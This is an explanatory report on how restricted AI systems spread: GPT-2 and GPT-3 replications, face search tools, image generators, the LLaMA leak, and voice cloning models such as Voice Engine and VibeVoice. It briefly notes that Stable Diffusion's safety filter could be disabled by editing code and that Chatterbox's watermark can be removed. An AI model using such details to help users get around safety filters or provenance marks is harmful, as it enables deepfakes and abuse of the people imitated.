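The API's protection depended on nobody else offering a similar model without such controls. Outsiders first matched GPT-3's smaller versions. In June 2021 EleutherAI, a research collective that Leahy had helped to found, published the weights of GPT-J. It had 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as a GPT-3 version of similar size, but the full GPT-3 was almost thirty times larger. EleutherAI wanted to replicate the full model too, but reached only 20 billion parameters, with GPT-NeoX-20B.

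### Cottier's study of how GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier investigated the spread of these models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). The study took about 500 hours and drew on public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Cottier examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and classed seven of them as "GPT-3-like". To qualify, a model had to generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, use all its parameters for each prediction, and have taken at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took. To meet the stricter definition of replication, a developer had to train a model with the same design from scratch and come within 2% of the original's performance on the same tests.

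In December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, Google's DeepMind laboratory finished a better model called Gopher. It did not publish the results until December 2021, so anyone relying on public announcements during that year would have overestimated OpenAI's lead.

The first deliberate replication of GPT-3 that Cottier counted as successful was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It only just qualified, scoring about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and Cottier later acknowledged having missed evidence that bears on whether it should count. Researchers needed Meta's approval to download the weights, though hundreds or thousands of people were probably eligible. BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, was available to everyone by July 2022. But Cottier was 90% confident that, as of mid-November, no model that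 anyone could freely and immediately download was clearly better than GPT-3.

Others therefore took seven months to catch up with GPT-3 by the skill test. They took at most 21 months by the access test, since Shevlane wrote in February 2022 that a few other companies were offering similar models through APIs, probably with less monitoring. By the safeguards test, they took about 26 months if BLOOM was good enough, and at least 29 if it was not. A comparable model that anyone could download thus took roughly four times as long to appear for GPT-3 as for GPT-2.

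The cost of computing was the main obstacle to rebuilding GPT-3. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on the final training run and $49 million in total, including experiments and failed attempts, with a plausible range of $15 million to $130 million for the total. Meta's final run two years later cost only about $1.7million, partly because its chips were up to six times more efficient. The second obstacle was expertise. Cottier thinks four people with two years' experience training large language models could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with about $10 million for computing, but that with $2 million only the top three to seven laboratories could have. As far as Cottier could tell, nobody built a GPT-3-like model in those two years without a well-funded AI company involved, so no students repeated what Gokaslan and Cohen had done with GPT-2.

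Sponsors could cover the cost of computing for smaller groups. French research agencies gave BigScience €3 million worth of computing to train BLOOM, and the cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free computing in return for testing its hardware.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI's disclosure of GPT-3's main training settings saved EleutherAI only about a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but Meta by only two weeks. Withholding code therefore seems to hinder small groups much more than large companies, which can write their own.

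In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Cottier judges that publicity sped up diffusion more than any other factor. GPT-3 showed that simply making a language model much larger could produce impressive abilities, which other leading laboratories had not fully appreciated. Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3 brought similar work at Google and DeepMind forward by six months, with a possible range of one to eighteen months.

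OpenAI had tried to avoid this attention. A senior employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper and deliberately made it dull. But in July 2020 the first API users, who could use GPT-3 while OpenAI kept control of the weights, began posting examples of it writing working software. Within about a week, the number of tweets mentioning the model rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours.

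### Does rebuilding show that withholding was useless?

AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, infers from the Brown project that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have replicated GPT-2. This is true, but few potential abusers had both, so the replications don't prove the usual claim that OpenAI's caution achieved nothing. The people known to have rebuilt GPT-2 were researchers and students, most of them with Google's help. A government agency could easily have afforded the same work, so the delay probably made little difference to it. A small-time spammer would have needed machine-learning skills and at least several thousand dollars, or would have had to wait for someone else to publish a copy.

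For most potential abusers, then, the delay ended when one capable group decided to publish, which is why the number of capable groups matters so much. If each group independently has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 27% with three groups (1 − 0.9³) and 65% with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real groups influence each other, as Hugging Face and AI21 showed, but the calculation helps explain why GPT-3, which few groups could afford to build, stayed out of general circulation for longer than GPT-2.

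Publication matters even more when a model is expensive to train but cheap to run. Cottier estimates that someone with BLOOM's weights could generate 150 million words in a day for $240, while the same amount of text from OpenAI's API would cost $4,000. A very good computer science graduate would need about three months to prepare to run BLOOM this way. Many people who could never train such a model could do that.

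The catch-up times are also an imperfect measure of how long secrecy lasts, because OpenAI's announcement influenced other developers' decisions. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had given GPT-2 a mystique, which made it "much cooler" to replicate. The Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 and give researchers a public model for comparison, so they would have had little reason to build OpenGPT-2 if OpenAI had released the original. But the announcement also persuaded several companies to hold back models they had already trained. It is hard to tell whether it lengthened or shortened the delay overall.

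A developer that kept quiet about its model might stay ahead for longer. Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover GPT-3's abilities or the research behind them, again with a range of one to eighteen months. But secrecy would also have left defenders with no warning.

Falling costs eventually make almost any model of this kind easy to rebuild. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes a program that retrains the smallest GPT-2 at that price. Rebuilding alone does not prove that a delay was useless, since the same argument would rule out almost every delay. Withholding GPT-2 delayed access by about six months for people who could not build the model themselves, and by much less for those who could.

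A better argument against the delay is that few of the people it hindered seem to have wanted GPT-2. OpenGPT-2 had been available to anyone for 75 days when OpenAI released the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse. That is a short period, and OpenAI could not see everything, but the lack of strong evidence is more relevant to whether the delay prevented harm than the fact that two students could train a copy.

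## Face recognition, image generators and LLaMA: how outsiders ended the restrictions

Eight years before GPT-2, Google built a system that could name people from photographs and decided not to release it. Google held back much longer than OpenAI did, but an independent company eventually built a face search engine that offered the same service. OpenAI and Google limited their image generators in 2022, but a rival undercut those limits by publishing an image generator's weights. Meta restricted its language model LLaMA in 2023, but someone leaked it.

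### Face search at Google and Facebook

Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, disclosed the decision to withhold face recognition at a technology conference on 31 May 2011. Simpson (2011), in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, quotes him as saying "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Schmidt added that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then withheld. Later that year he told an audience in Minnesota that the system had a 50% chance of identifying someone who faced the camera if at least 13 pictures of that person were online, the Star Tribune reported.

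Schmidt said he feared that someone such as a dictator would misuse the technology, according to Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter interviewed in *'Too dangerous'* (Allyn, 2023). Google also had a commercial reason for caution. Earlier in May 2011, Schmidt had warned that popularising face recognition might lead governments to pass sweeping laws with unintended consequences (IAPP, *Schmidt*, 2011).

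Facebook built a similar tool. In Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, Hill describes a video of Facebook engineers testing a smartphone fixed to the brim of a baseball cap. When the wearer looked at a colleague, the phone called out their name. Facebook held the tool back, and Hill found that both companies considered such a product unethical and possibly illegal.

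Google and Facebook withheld one use of face recognition, naming a stranger from a photo, without giving up the technology. Facebook suggested names for friends in users' photos, and in July 2011 Google bought Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, a face recognition company. Simpson, a consumer advocate, took the purchase as a sign that Schmidt's words meant little, but the companies could improve the software and still withhold that use.

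### Who offered it instead

In February 2016 the Moscow company NTechLab launched FindFace, the first public face-search service. Global Voices says its makers promoted it as a dating aid. Users photographed a stranger, and FindFace searched for the face on VK, Russia's largest social network. According to South China Morning Post's *The end of anonymity?*, it could identify passers-by with about 70% accuracy if they had a profile on the network, which had some 200 million accounts. FindFace could not find anyone who did not use VK, but if it counts as comparable, the catch-up time was a little under five years by both the skill test and the access test.

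Clearview AI, a New York start-up, built a much broader search tool by copying billions of photos from websites such as Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn without asking the people in them. It sold the tool to police. Hill learned of the company in November 2019 from a confidential legal memo. According to the memo, as she recounts in Marketplace's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI could change privacy as we know it* (2023), more than 200 law enforcement agencies were using the tool. Clearview had 3 billion faces in its database when her first article appeared in January 2020. In a later talk published by UVA Law, she put the figure at 40 billion.

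Clearview matched the skill of Google's system within eight and a half years, and probably sooner, since it had been operating in secret. It did not pass the access test, because it sold mainly to police. PimEyes, a face search site that two Polish programmers founded in 2017, did pass, because anyone can use it. Hill thought it worked poorly when she first tried it, some time after her Clearview story, but by October 2023 Allyn described it as one of the most powerful face recognition tools open to the public. A good public face search of the wider web therefore took about nine to twelve years to appear. PimEyes tells users to search only for themselves or for people who have agreed, but does nothing to enforce this, so it comes close to passing the safeguards test too.

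### Why this restraint lasted for years

Few outsiders could have built a good face search engine in 2011. Google had vast numbers of photos and plenty of computing power, and its system still failed half the time. Over the next few years computers and machine learning improved, people posted many more photos, and programmers shared face recognition algorithms freely. By the late 2010s Hoan Ton-That, whose earlier products included iPhone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair, could use these photos and algorithms to build Clearview. The Brown students who copied GPT-2 didn't have to wait years, because OpenAI had published its method and Google gave them computing power.

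The companies that could have built a face search engine earlier also had good reasons not to. A 2008 Illinois law penalises companies that scan residents' faces without consent, and Facebook worried about breaking it. Hill remembers a federal workshop at which industry representatives, officials and privacy advocates agreed only that nobody should release an app for identifying strangers. Incentives probably mattered more than the agreement. A large company that launches a face search engine can expect lawsuits and angry users, whereas a researcher who publishes a language model gains a reputation and citations.

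A start-up with no reputation to lose could ignore all this. Hill calls Clearview's advantage "ethical arbitrage", meaning it profited by doing what more cautious companies would not. Al Gidari, a privacy professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, expected many more companies like it because "there is no monopoly on math".

Hill spoke to one PimEyes user who had looked up the real names of women in pornography and then searched for naked pictures of his female Facebook friends. This is close to what privacy advocates had feared. The chief executive of PimEyes told Allyn that people exaggerate the abuse and that the company had intercepted only a few hundred cases, but it has no way to check whose face a user is searching for, so it will miss most of them. Police use has also caused harm. A man from Atlanta spent a week in jail after Clearview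 wrongly matched him to a theft in Louisiana.

The years of restraint spared people some of this, but companies and lawmakers did little to prepare during them. The United States still had no federal law on face recognition in 2023. Google and Facebook went on hosting the photos that Clearview would copy. When Hill exposed the company, many of the affected websites sent letters demanding that it stop, but none had sued by the time of her interview with Fresh Air. The older Illinois law achieved more. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to sue Clearview, which agreed in a 2022 settlement not to give businesses and private individuals access to its database.

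Facebook's successor, Meta, has since come close to ending its own restraint on face recognition. In June 2026 WIRED reported that the app for Meta's smart glasses contained unreleased code, called NameTag, to recognise the faces of people the wearer looked at. The code had been in the app since January (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026), although Meta had said publicly that it had made no final decision about face recognition. In April, more than 70 advocacy groups had demanded that Meta drop the feature (EPIC, *WIRED*, 2026). Meta removed the code within two days of WIRED's report and denied that the two events were related. The EFF, which had confirmed that the code was there, notes that Meta would not say whether it planned to bring NameTag back.

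### DALL-E 2 and its rivals

Restrictions on image generators lasted for months. On 6 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. At first it let only about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users try the model. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and gave more people access in stages, while other developers announced or released similar models.

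| Date in 2022 | Access to DALL-E 2 | Other image generators |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 200 trusted users | |
| May | From 18 May, up to 1,000 more people a week | Google announces Imagen on 23 May but withholds it |
| June | | Google announces Parti on 22 June but withholds it |
| July | From 20 July, invitations to 1 million people | Midjourney opens to the public on 12 July |
| August | | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights on 22 August |
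| September | From 28 September, anyone who signs up | |

Imagen caught up with DALL-E 2 in 47 days by the skill test, since human judges in Google's own comparison preferred its pictures. Midjourney's early version caught up in about 14 weeks by the access test, if it was good enough to count. Stable Diffusion caught up in 138 days by the safeguards test, although it was worse than DALL-E 2 at following complicated descriptions. OpenAI dropped its waiting list 37 days later.

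Google gave several reasons for withholding Imagen. People might use it for harassment or misinformation, and Google had trained it partly on unfiltered material from the web, including a collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs. In Google's tests, Imagen also tended to show people with lighter skin and to follow Western stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. Google raised similar concerns about Parti and said it would not release the models, code or data without further safeguards. Fear of misuse was only one motive, since a model that reproduces stereotypes can do harm even when nobody means to abuse it.

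OpenAI had some of the same worries but hoped to learn from a limited group of users. In a passage of its risk assessment quoted in the AI Incident Database, it also warned that even a harmless preview of the model could lead others to invest more in such technology. Publicity had probably sped up the spread of GPT-3 in the same way.

### What the preview months produced

By mid-May 2022, early users of DALL·E 2 had made more than 3 million images. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, that would mean fewer than 1,500 flagged images and about 450 confirmed violations. OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. These figures are weak evidence of how the general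 public would have used the system, because OpenAI had chosen the users and asked them not to share realistic faces.

OpenAI changed DALL-E 2's safeguards over time. According to its *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), by July it was rejecting uploaded photos with realistic faces and requests for pictures of public figures, and had made its filters for violent, sexual and political content more accurate. It also started adjusting how DALL-E 2 handled descriptions that did not specify a person's race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports an internal test in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images showed people of diverse backgrounds after this change.

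Before the preview, OpenAI had already removed violent and sexual images from the training data, about 5% of the total according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. The filtering amplified biases in the images that remained. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training than others.

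In September OpenAI allowed users to upload and edit real faces again, saying that better detection of abusive images had made this possible. It gave a similar explanation for dropping the waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits months of learning from users, who by then numbered more than 1.5 million. Competition from Stable Diffusion may have hastened the end of the waiting list, since customers could now go elsewhere instead of waiting. But it may not have been the only reason, because OpenAI had been expanding access since May and had announced the million invitations a month before Stable Diffusion came out.

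### Whether open weights made the safeguards pointless

Researchers in Munich and at the company Runway developed Stable Diffusion, and the start-up Stability AI paid for the computing. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, said training cost about $600,000, a twentieth of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final training run. The model could run on a good gaming computer. Its licence prohibited various harmful uses, and the software released with it blocked sexual images, but users could switch off the filter by changing a few lines of code.

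Anyone determined to make pictures that OpenAI prohibited could now use Stable Diffusion instead, so OpenAI's filters on requests and uploads could no longer stop them, however much the filters had improved during the preview. The filters still mattered for people who used DALL-E 2 for convenience and would not have set up another program to get around a refusal. OpenAI also kept using filters in later models. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a similar combination of refusals and classifiers for DALL-E 2's 2023 successor, and *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes filters on requests, uploaded pictures and finished images in a model from 2026.

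Filtering the training data is the one measure that also offers some protection in an open-weight model, because users cannot simply switch it off. In November 2022, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but it loosened the filter in the next version after many users complained. Even with the stricter filter, users could keep using the first model or retrain the new one on the missing material.

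Google kept the weights of Imagen and Parti private, and began offering Imagen to business customers in 2023. It retained control of its own models, but this did little to stop people from generating deceptive images once Stability had released Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It wanted researchers without much computing power to be able to study them. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth of its size. Meta published the code for running the models but sent the weights only to applicants it had approved, chiefly researchers at universities, public bodies and companies, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta said it chose these terms to prevent misuse.

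About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, using a file-sharing system in which anyone who downloads a file can help distribute it. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall those people had already downloaded. It had been unclear how BLOOM compared with GPT-3, but by early March 2023, 33 months after the GPT-3 paper, anyone willing to ignore the licence could download a model better than GPT-3.

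Programmers quickly made LLaMA easier to use. On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest version on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, a Stanford group announced that it had spent less than $600 training the same version to follow instructions, using examples generated by one of OpenAI's models. The leak allowed people without Meta's approval to do the same, though the Stanford researchers had not needed it.

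Vetting users protects model weights much less well than it protects an API. A developer can cut off access when an API user shares a password, but an approved recipient of weights can pass a fully working copy to someone who never applied for access or accepted a licence.

Giving model weights to a large group is risky even if each recipient is trustworthy. If Meta approved 1,000 people and each independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, on purpose or through a hacked computer, the probability of at least one leak would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A developer can close the account of a single bad API user, but a single leak of the weights can make the model available to everyone.

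Meta defended its approach after the leak and said it would continue to share its models with researchers. The leak had shown that the approval process offered little protection, and Meta responded by largely dropping it in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

### Which restrictions last

Google's face search system and the weights of DALL-E 2 did not leak. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can apparently control it for years. LLaMA was the only one of these systems to leak, and Meta had already given copies to outsiders.

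Developers can withhold their own technology much more easily than they can keep others from offering the same thing, because a single willing group can end the delay, as with GPT-2. With face search, this took years because few companies had the necessary photos and skill, and most of those that did feared the legal and public reaction. With image generators, it took months because $600,000 was enough to train a good one and Stability AI believed in releasing it.

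Legal limits apply even to companies that disagree with them. Hill compares face recognition to the listening devices that alarmed Americans in the 1960s. Congress and the states restricted those devices, which is why most surveillance cameras in American cities still record no sound. The Illinois law likewise narrowed Clearview's market after voluntary restraint had failed. But such laws work only where courts can reach the company. When Hill gave her talk, PimEyes had its headquarters in the United Arab Emirates, its legal services in the Caribbean and its chief executive in the country of Georgia.

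## Voice Engine and other voice-cloning systems kept from the public

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's speech from a 15-second sample, and said it would not release the model widely because people might misuse it. By then anyone could clone a voice with a paid service or free software, whereas the public could not get anything as good as GPT-2 or DALL-E 2 elsewhere when OpenAI announced them. Microsoft and Meta had also withheld voice-cloning systems.

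### How a model copies a voice from a short recording

Developers used to build a synthetic voice by recording one speaker for hours and training a model on the recordings. Newer systems are first trained on many speakers, then need only a short sample of a new speaker to imitate that voice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the model copies a voice. OpenAI trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts, and it learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given text, allowing for differences in voice, accent and style. To copy someone, a user supplies a 15-second recording, its transcript and the new text. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until the result sounds like that speaker reading the new text. The recording is an input, like the text, and OpenAI does not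 retrain the model for each speaker.

Microsoft's VALL-E, announced in January 2023, does the same job but works more like GPT-2. A separate program divides each second of speech into 75 steps and describes each step with eight codes, so a three-second recording becomes 1,800 codes. VALL-E uses these codes and the new text to predict the codes that should come next, much as GPT-2 predicts the next word. The separate program then turns the predicted codes back into sound. The new speech keeps the original voice because a sudden change of speaker would be an unlikely continuation.

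A short sample is enough to clone a voice because the model has already learned in training how words sound and how voices differ. Microsoft trained VALL-E on about 60,000 hours of English from more than 7,000 speakers. The sample only has to supply what distinguishes the speaker from others, such as pitch, accent and pace, and almost every second of speech contains some of that information. At an ordinary speaking rate, 15 seconds holds fewer than 40 words, but the model can imitate the speaker saying words that are not in the sample. When OpenAI gave Voice Engine a sample of a French speaker and had it generate English, the speech had a French accent.

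A short sample does not show how someone sounds in every mood. OpenAI warns in its current developer guide that its model copies the tone, energy and pauses of the recording, and advises customers to record exactly the voice they want. A clone made from a calm interview may therefore sound unconvincing in a faked plea for help.

### What OpenAI released and what it held back

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022. It used the model for ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2023, and in November offered it to other developers through an API with six preset voices, each made from a 15-second sample recorded by a professional actor. Commenting on OpenAI's post *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, Willison (2024) was surprised that OpenAI had made these voices from such short recordings.

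The public had been using Voice Engine for six months when OpenAI announced that it was withholding the system. During that time, users could not supply new voices. Google and Facebook had similarly used face recognition in their products but would not let users identify strangers.

OpenAI began testing custom voices with a few partners in late 2023. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes several of their projects. HeyGen, a video company, translated recordings while keeping the speaker's own voice. Dimagi, which makes software for community health workers, used the technology to give these workers feedback in languages such as Swahili. Livox offered more natural voices to people who cannot speak. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using a video recorded for a school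 project.

The partners had to get explicit, informed consent from anyone whose voice they copied and tell listeners that the speech was AI-generated. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also monitored how partners used the system and added a watermark, a hidden signal that lets it trace audio back to the model.

OpenAI had planned a larger launch. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), citing TechCrunch, says that the company meant to offer custom voices to 100 developers on 7 March 2024, favouring applications with a social benefit or an innovative and responsible use, and had already set prices. OpenAI postponed that launch but applied to trademark the name Voice Engine on 19 March, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024). Ten days later it announced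 the model without letting anyone sign up. BGR suggests that OpenAI wanted to avoid controversy in an election year, and OpenAI itself mentioned the election when it described the risks.

### VALL-E, Voicebox and VibeVoice

Microsoft published a paper and audio samples for VALL-E, but not the code or weights. It warned that people could use such a model to impersonate someone or to fool systems that identify customers by voice. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second sample. When Meta ran the generated speech through transcription software, 1.9% of the words came out wrong, against 5.9% for VALL-E. Meta withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse, but it published a paper on the method and described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech.

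A year later, Microsoft reported that VALL-E 2 had matched human recordings on two standard sets of test sentences. It called the model purely a research project and said it had no plans to turn it into a product or give the public access.

These papers helped other developers build similar systems. In August 2023 an independent programmer published a working model based on VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual version of VALL-E. In October 2024 researchers in China published the weights of F5-TTS, which used the same general technique as Voicebox. Microsoft and Meta had withheld their finished models but published much of what a capable group needed to build its own, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

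Microsoft withheld VALL-E but still sells voice cloning through its cloud business, Azure, whose "personal voice" feature copies a user's voice from a short sample. Microsoft requires customers to apply for access and supply a recording of the speaker's consent. Like OpenAI, it was willing to sell voice cloning to approved customers but not to let everyone use it unsupervised.

In August 2025 Microsoft departed from this policy and published VibeVoice, a model for making long recordings such as podcasts. It could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers and could copy their voices from samples. Microsoft had added a hidden watermark and an audible notice that the speech was AI-generated. In early September, less than two weeks after the release, it disabled the project's code page because it had found people using VibeVoice in ways that conflicted with the model's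 intended purpose. Microsoft did not say what they had done, so it is unclear how serious the misuse was.

By then it was too late to withdraw the model, because Microsoft had released it under a licence that let anyone copy, change and share it, and users had reposted the code and weights. When Microsoft later restored the page, it left out the code for generating speech. In December 2025 it published a smaller VibeVoice model with preset voices and no ready way to add new ones, saying this would reduce the risk of deepfakes. OpenAI had placed the same restriction on Voice Engine in 2023, but Microsoft adopted it only after a more capable version was in circulation.

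### Comparable systems before and after the announcement

The start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023, less than three weeks after Microsoft announced VALL-E. By the time of OpenAI's announcement, ElevenLabs had recently raised $80 million and said that people at more than 40% of Fortune 500 companies used its service, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Free alternatives were also available. The German company Coqui published the weights of XTTS in September 2023, and the AI company MyShell released OpenVoice with academic collaborators in January 2024.

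| System | When the public could use it | How | Relative to OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | January 2023 | Online service | 14 months earlier |
| XTTS | September 2023 | Downloadable weights | 6 months earlier |
| OpenVoice | January 2024 | Downloadable weights | 3 months earlier |
| F5-TTS | October 2024 | Downloadable weights | 6 months later |
| Chatterbox | May 2025 | Downloadable weights | 14 months later |
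| Qwen3-TTS | January 2026 | Downloadable weights | 22 months later |

If these early systems were good enough to count as comparable, the catch-up time was minus 14 months by the access test and minus six months by the safeguards test. Coqui shut down in January 2024, but people could keep using XTTS because they had the weights.

The skill test is harder to apply because OpenAI never let independent researchers compare Voice Engine with its competitors. Ben's Bites, an AI newsletter, thought ElevenLabs and another start-up, Play.ht, already produced results similar to OpenAI's samples, but often needed more audio and adjustment. OpenAI had chosen the samples, so they probably showed the model at its best. If a system counts as comparable only when it matches Voice Engine's quality from 15 seconds of audio, the catch-up time may have been greater than zero.

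By 2025 that objection was much weaker. Resemble AI, which sells voice software, published Chatterbox for anyone to use and modify. In a listening test that the company commissioned, about 64% of listeners preferred Chatterbox to ElevenLabs, a leading paid service. Resemble AI had an interest in the result, but the test suggests that free software was competitive. Chatterbox watermarks its output, but users can remove that step. In January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen3-TTS, which copies a voice from three seconds of audio and speaks ten languages.

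OpenAI's early silence about Voice Engine did little to keep the company ahead, because several groups were already working on voice cloning and published enough research to help one another. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the model's cloning ability for well over a year after developing it, yet ElevenLabs was selling a similar service within a few months of the model's first version. ElevenLabs, XTTS and OpenVoice all came out before OpenAI's announcement, so it could not have inspired them.

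### What OpenAI asked others to do

In its announcement, OpenAI said that banks should stop using voices to verify customers, governments should consider rules to protect people's voices, the public should learn what AI can fake, and developers should adopt better ways of tracing recordings to their source. It also said that anyone offering voice cloning widely should check that speakers had knowingly agreed, and keep a "no-go voice list" to prevent copies of prominent people's voices.

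There is little sign that the request to banks succeeded. In July 2025, sixteen months after the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voice as proof of identity for moving large sums. Banks had an earlier warning in February 2023, when a journalist used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank.

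Lawmakers did more, although they had started before OpenAI's announcement. The US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes. Tennessee's governor signed a law protecting people's voices from unauthorised imitation on 21 March, eight days before OpenAI asked for such policies. California followed in September with limits on digital copies of performers. US senators introduced a national bill, the NO FAKES Act, in July 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025 because it had not passed.

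The idea of a no-go list also predated OpenAI's proposal. ElevenLabs had said in early 2024 that it would block cloning of the voices of candidates for US president and British prime minister. Such a list doesn't protect the relatives whom scammers imitate on the phone. Companies were slower to check consent. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six cloning products in 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had agreed.

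Progress on tracing recordings took longer but is easier to see. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI added watermarks to supported audio from its newest voice model and extended its public verification tool to detect them, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Watermarks help identify recordings from companies that use them, but a recording without one might be genuine or might come from one of the many open models that do not add them.

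Many people now know that voices can be cloned, but there is no good way to separate OpenAI's contribution to public education from that of news reports about scams and a fake call imitating President Biden in January 2024.

### From Voice Engine to Custom Voices

OpenAI kept the same restriction in later models. In June 2024 it said GPT-4o, a model that can produce speech directly, would use only preset voices. The company's next dedicated speech model, released in March 2025, let developers change the tone and accent of preset voices with written instructions, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI's new voice AI models gpt-4o-transcribe let you add speech* reported. In May 2025 OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was still testing Voice Engine with a limited group and learning from how they used it for speech therapy, customer support and video games.

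By the end of that year OpenAI was selling voice cloning under another name, Custom Voices. On 22 December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to the product, which was aimed at companies that wanted a distinctive voice for a brand or a customer service agent. OpenAI limited it to eligible customers "to ensure safe use of this technology".

Under OpenAI's current guide, an approved customer must upload two recordings of the same person to clone a voice. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence agreeing that OpenAI may make a synthetic model of their voice. The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate. OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the two voices do not match. Each organisation may have at most 20 cloned voices. The guide does not mention a no-go list, although OpenAI may still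 use one.

These checks would stop someone who has only a recording taken from social media. An impostor could fake the consent sentence with another cloning program, but someone who already had such a program would have little need for OpenAI's.

Any API customer can now have OpenAI create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent, without supplying a recording. In its guide, OpenAI tells customers not to describe a named person. ChatGPT still uses preset voices, with safeguards against imitating real people.

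As of 10 September 2026, developers still had to ask OpenAI's sales staff whether they were eligible to clone a voice (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). OpenAI had thus kept voice cloning from the general public for nearly two and a half years after announcing Voice Engine. It has not said whether Custom Voices uses a descendant of that model. Public use of the original model will probably end on 6 January 2027, when OpenAI shuts down tts-1 and tts-1-hd, the speech models it launched in November 2023.

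Google has adopted a more open policy. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company launched a model on 23 September 2026 that can clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio. Google requires a spoken statement of consent, checks that the speaker's voice matches the one being cloned, and adds a watermark and a digital record of the recording's origin. It began offering the model through its general API, which suggests it considered these checks sufficient without a separate sales process.

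### What withholding can still achieve

Because criminals could use other voice-cloning tools, withholding Voice Engine could only keep that one system from them. The benefit of withholding it therefore depended on how it differed from the other tools.

Voice Engine may have needed less audio than open models did. Politicians and actors have given hours of interviews, so a system that requires several minutes of speech can clone their voices almost as well as one that requires 15 seconds. A private person may appear in only one short video. If Voice Engine was better with short samples in 2024, withholding it gave such people some protection until open models improved. That is plausible, but no independent tests confirm it.

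Price probably mattered less. Engadget's *OpenAI says it can clone a voice from just 15 seconds* gives a planned price of $15 per million characters, or about 162,500 words. At 150 words a minute, that is about 18 hours of speech, so a one-minute message would cost just over a cent. SiliconANGLE reported that ElevenLabs charged significantly more, but even at ten times the price the message would cost about 14 cents, which would hardly deter someone hoping to steal thousands of dollars. A lower price matters more to honest customers and to someone sending messages to millions of people. In *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, Snell (2026) describes switching an audio newsletter to ElevenLabs when OpenAI announced that it would retire its older voices, and expecting to spend dollars a month instead of pennies.

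The best case for OpenAI's restraint is that it has so many users. By July 2026, more than 150 million people a week spoke to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features. A voice-cloning feature there would reach many people who would never look for a specialised service, including some who might copy a friend's voice as a joke or to bully them. BGR made this argument in 2025, pointing to the deepfakes people had made with ChatGPT's new image generator. The same reasoning applied to DALL-E 2's filters after Stable Diffusion came out.

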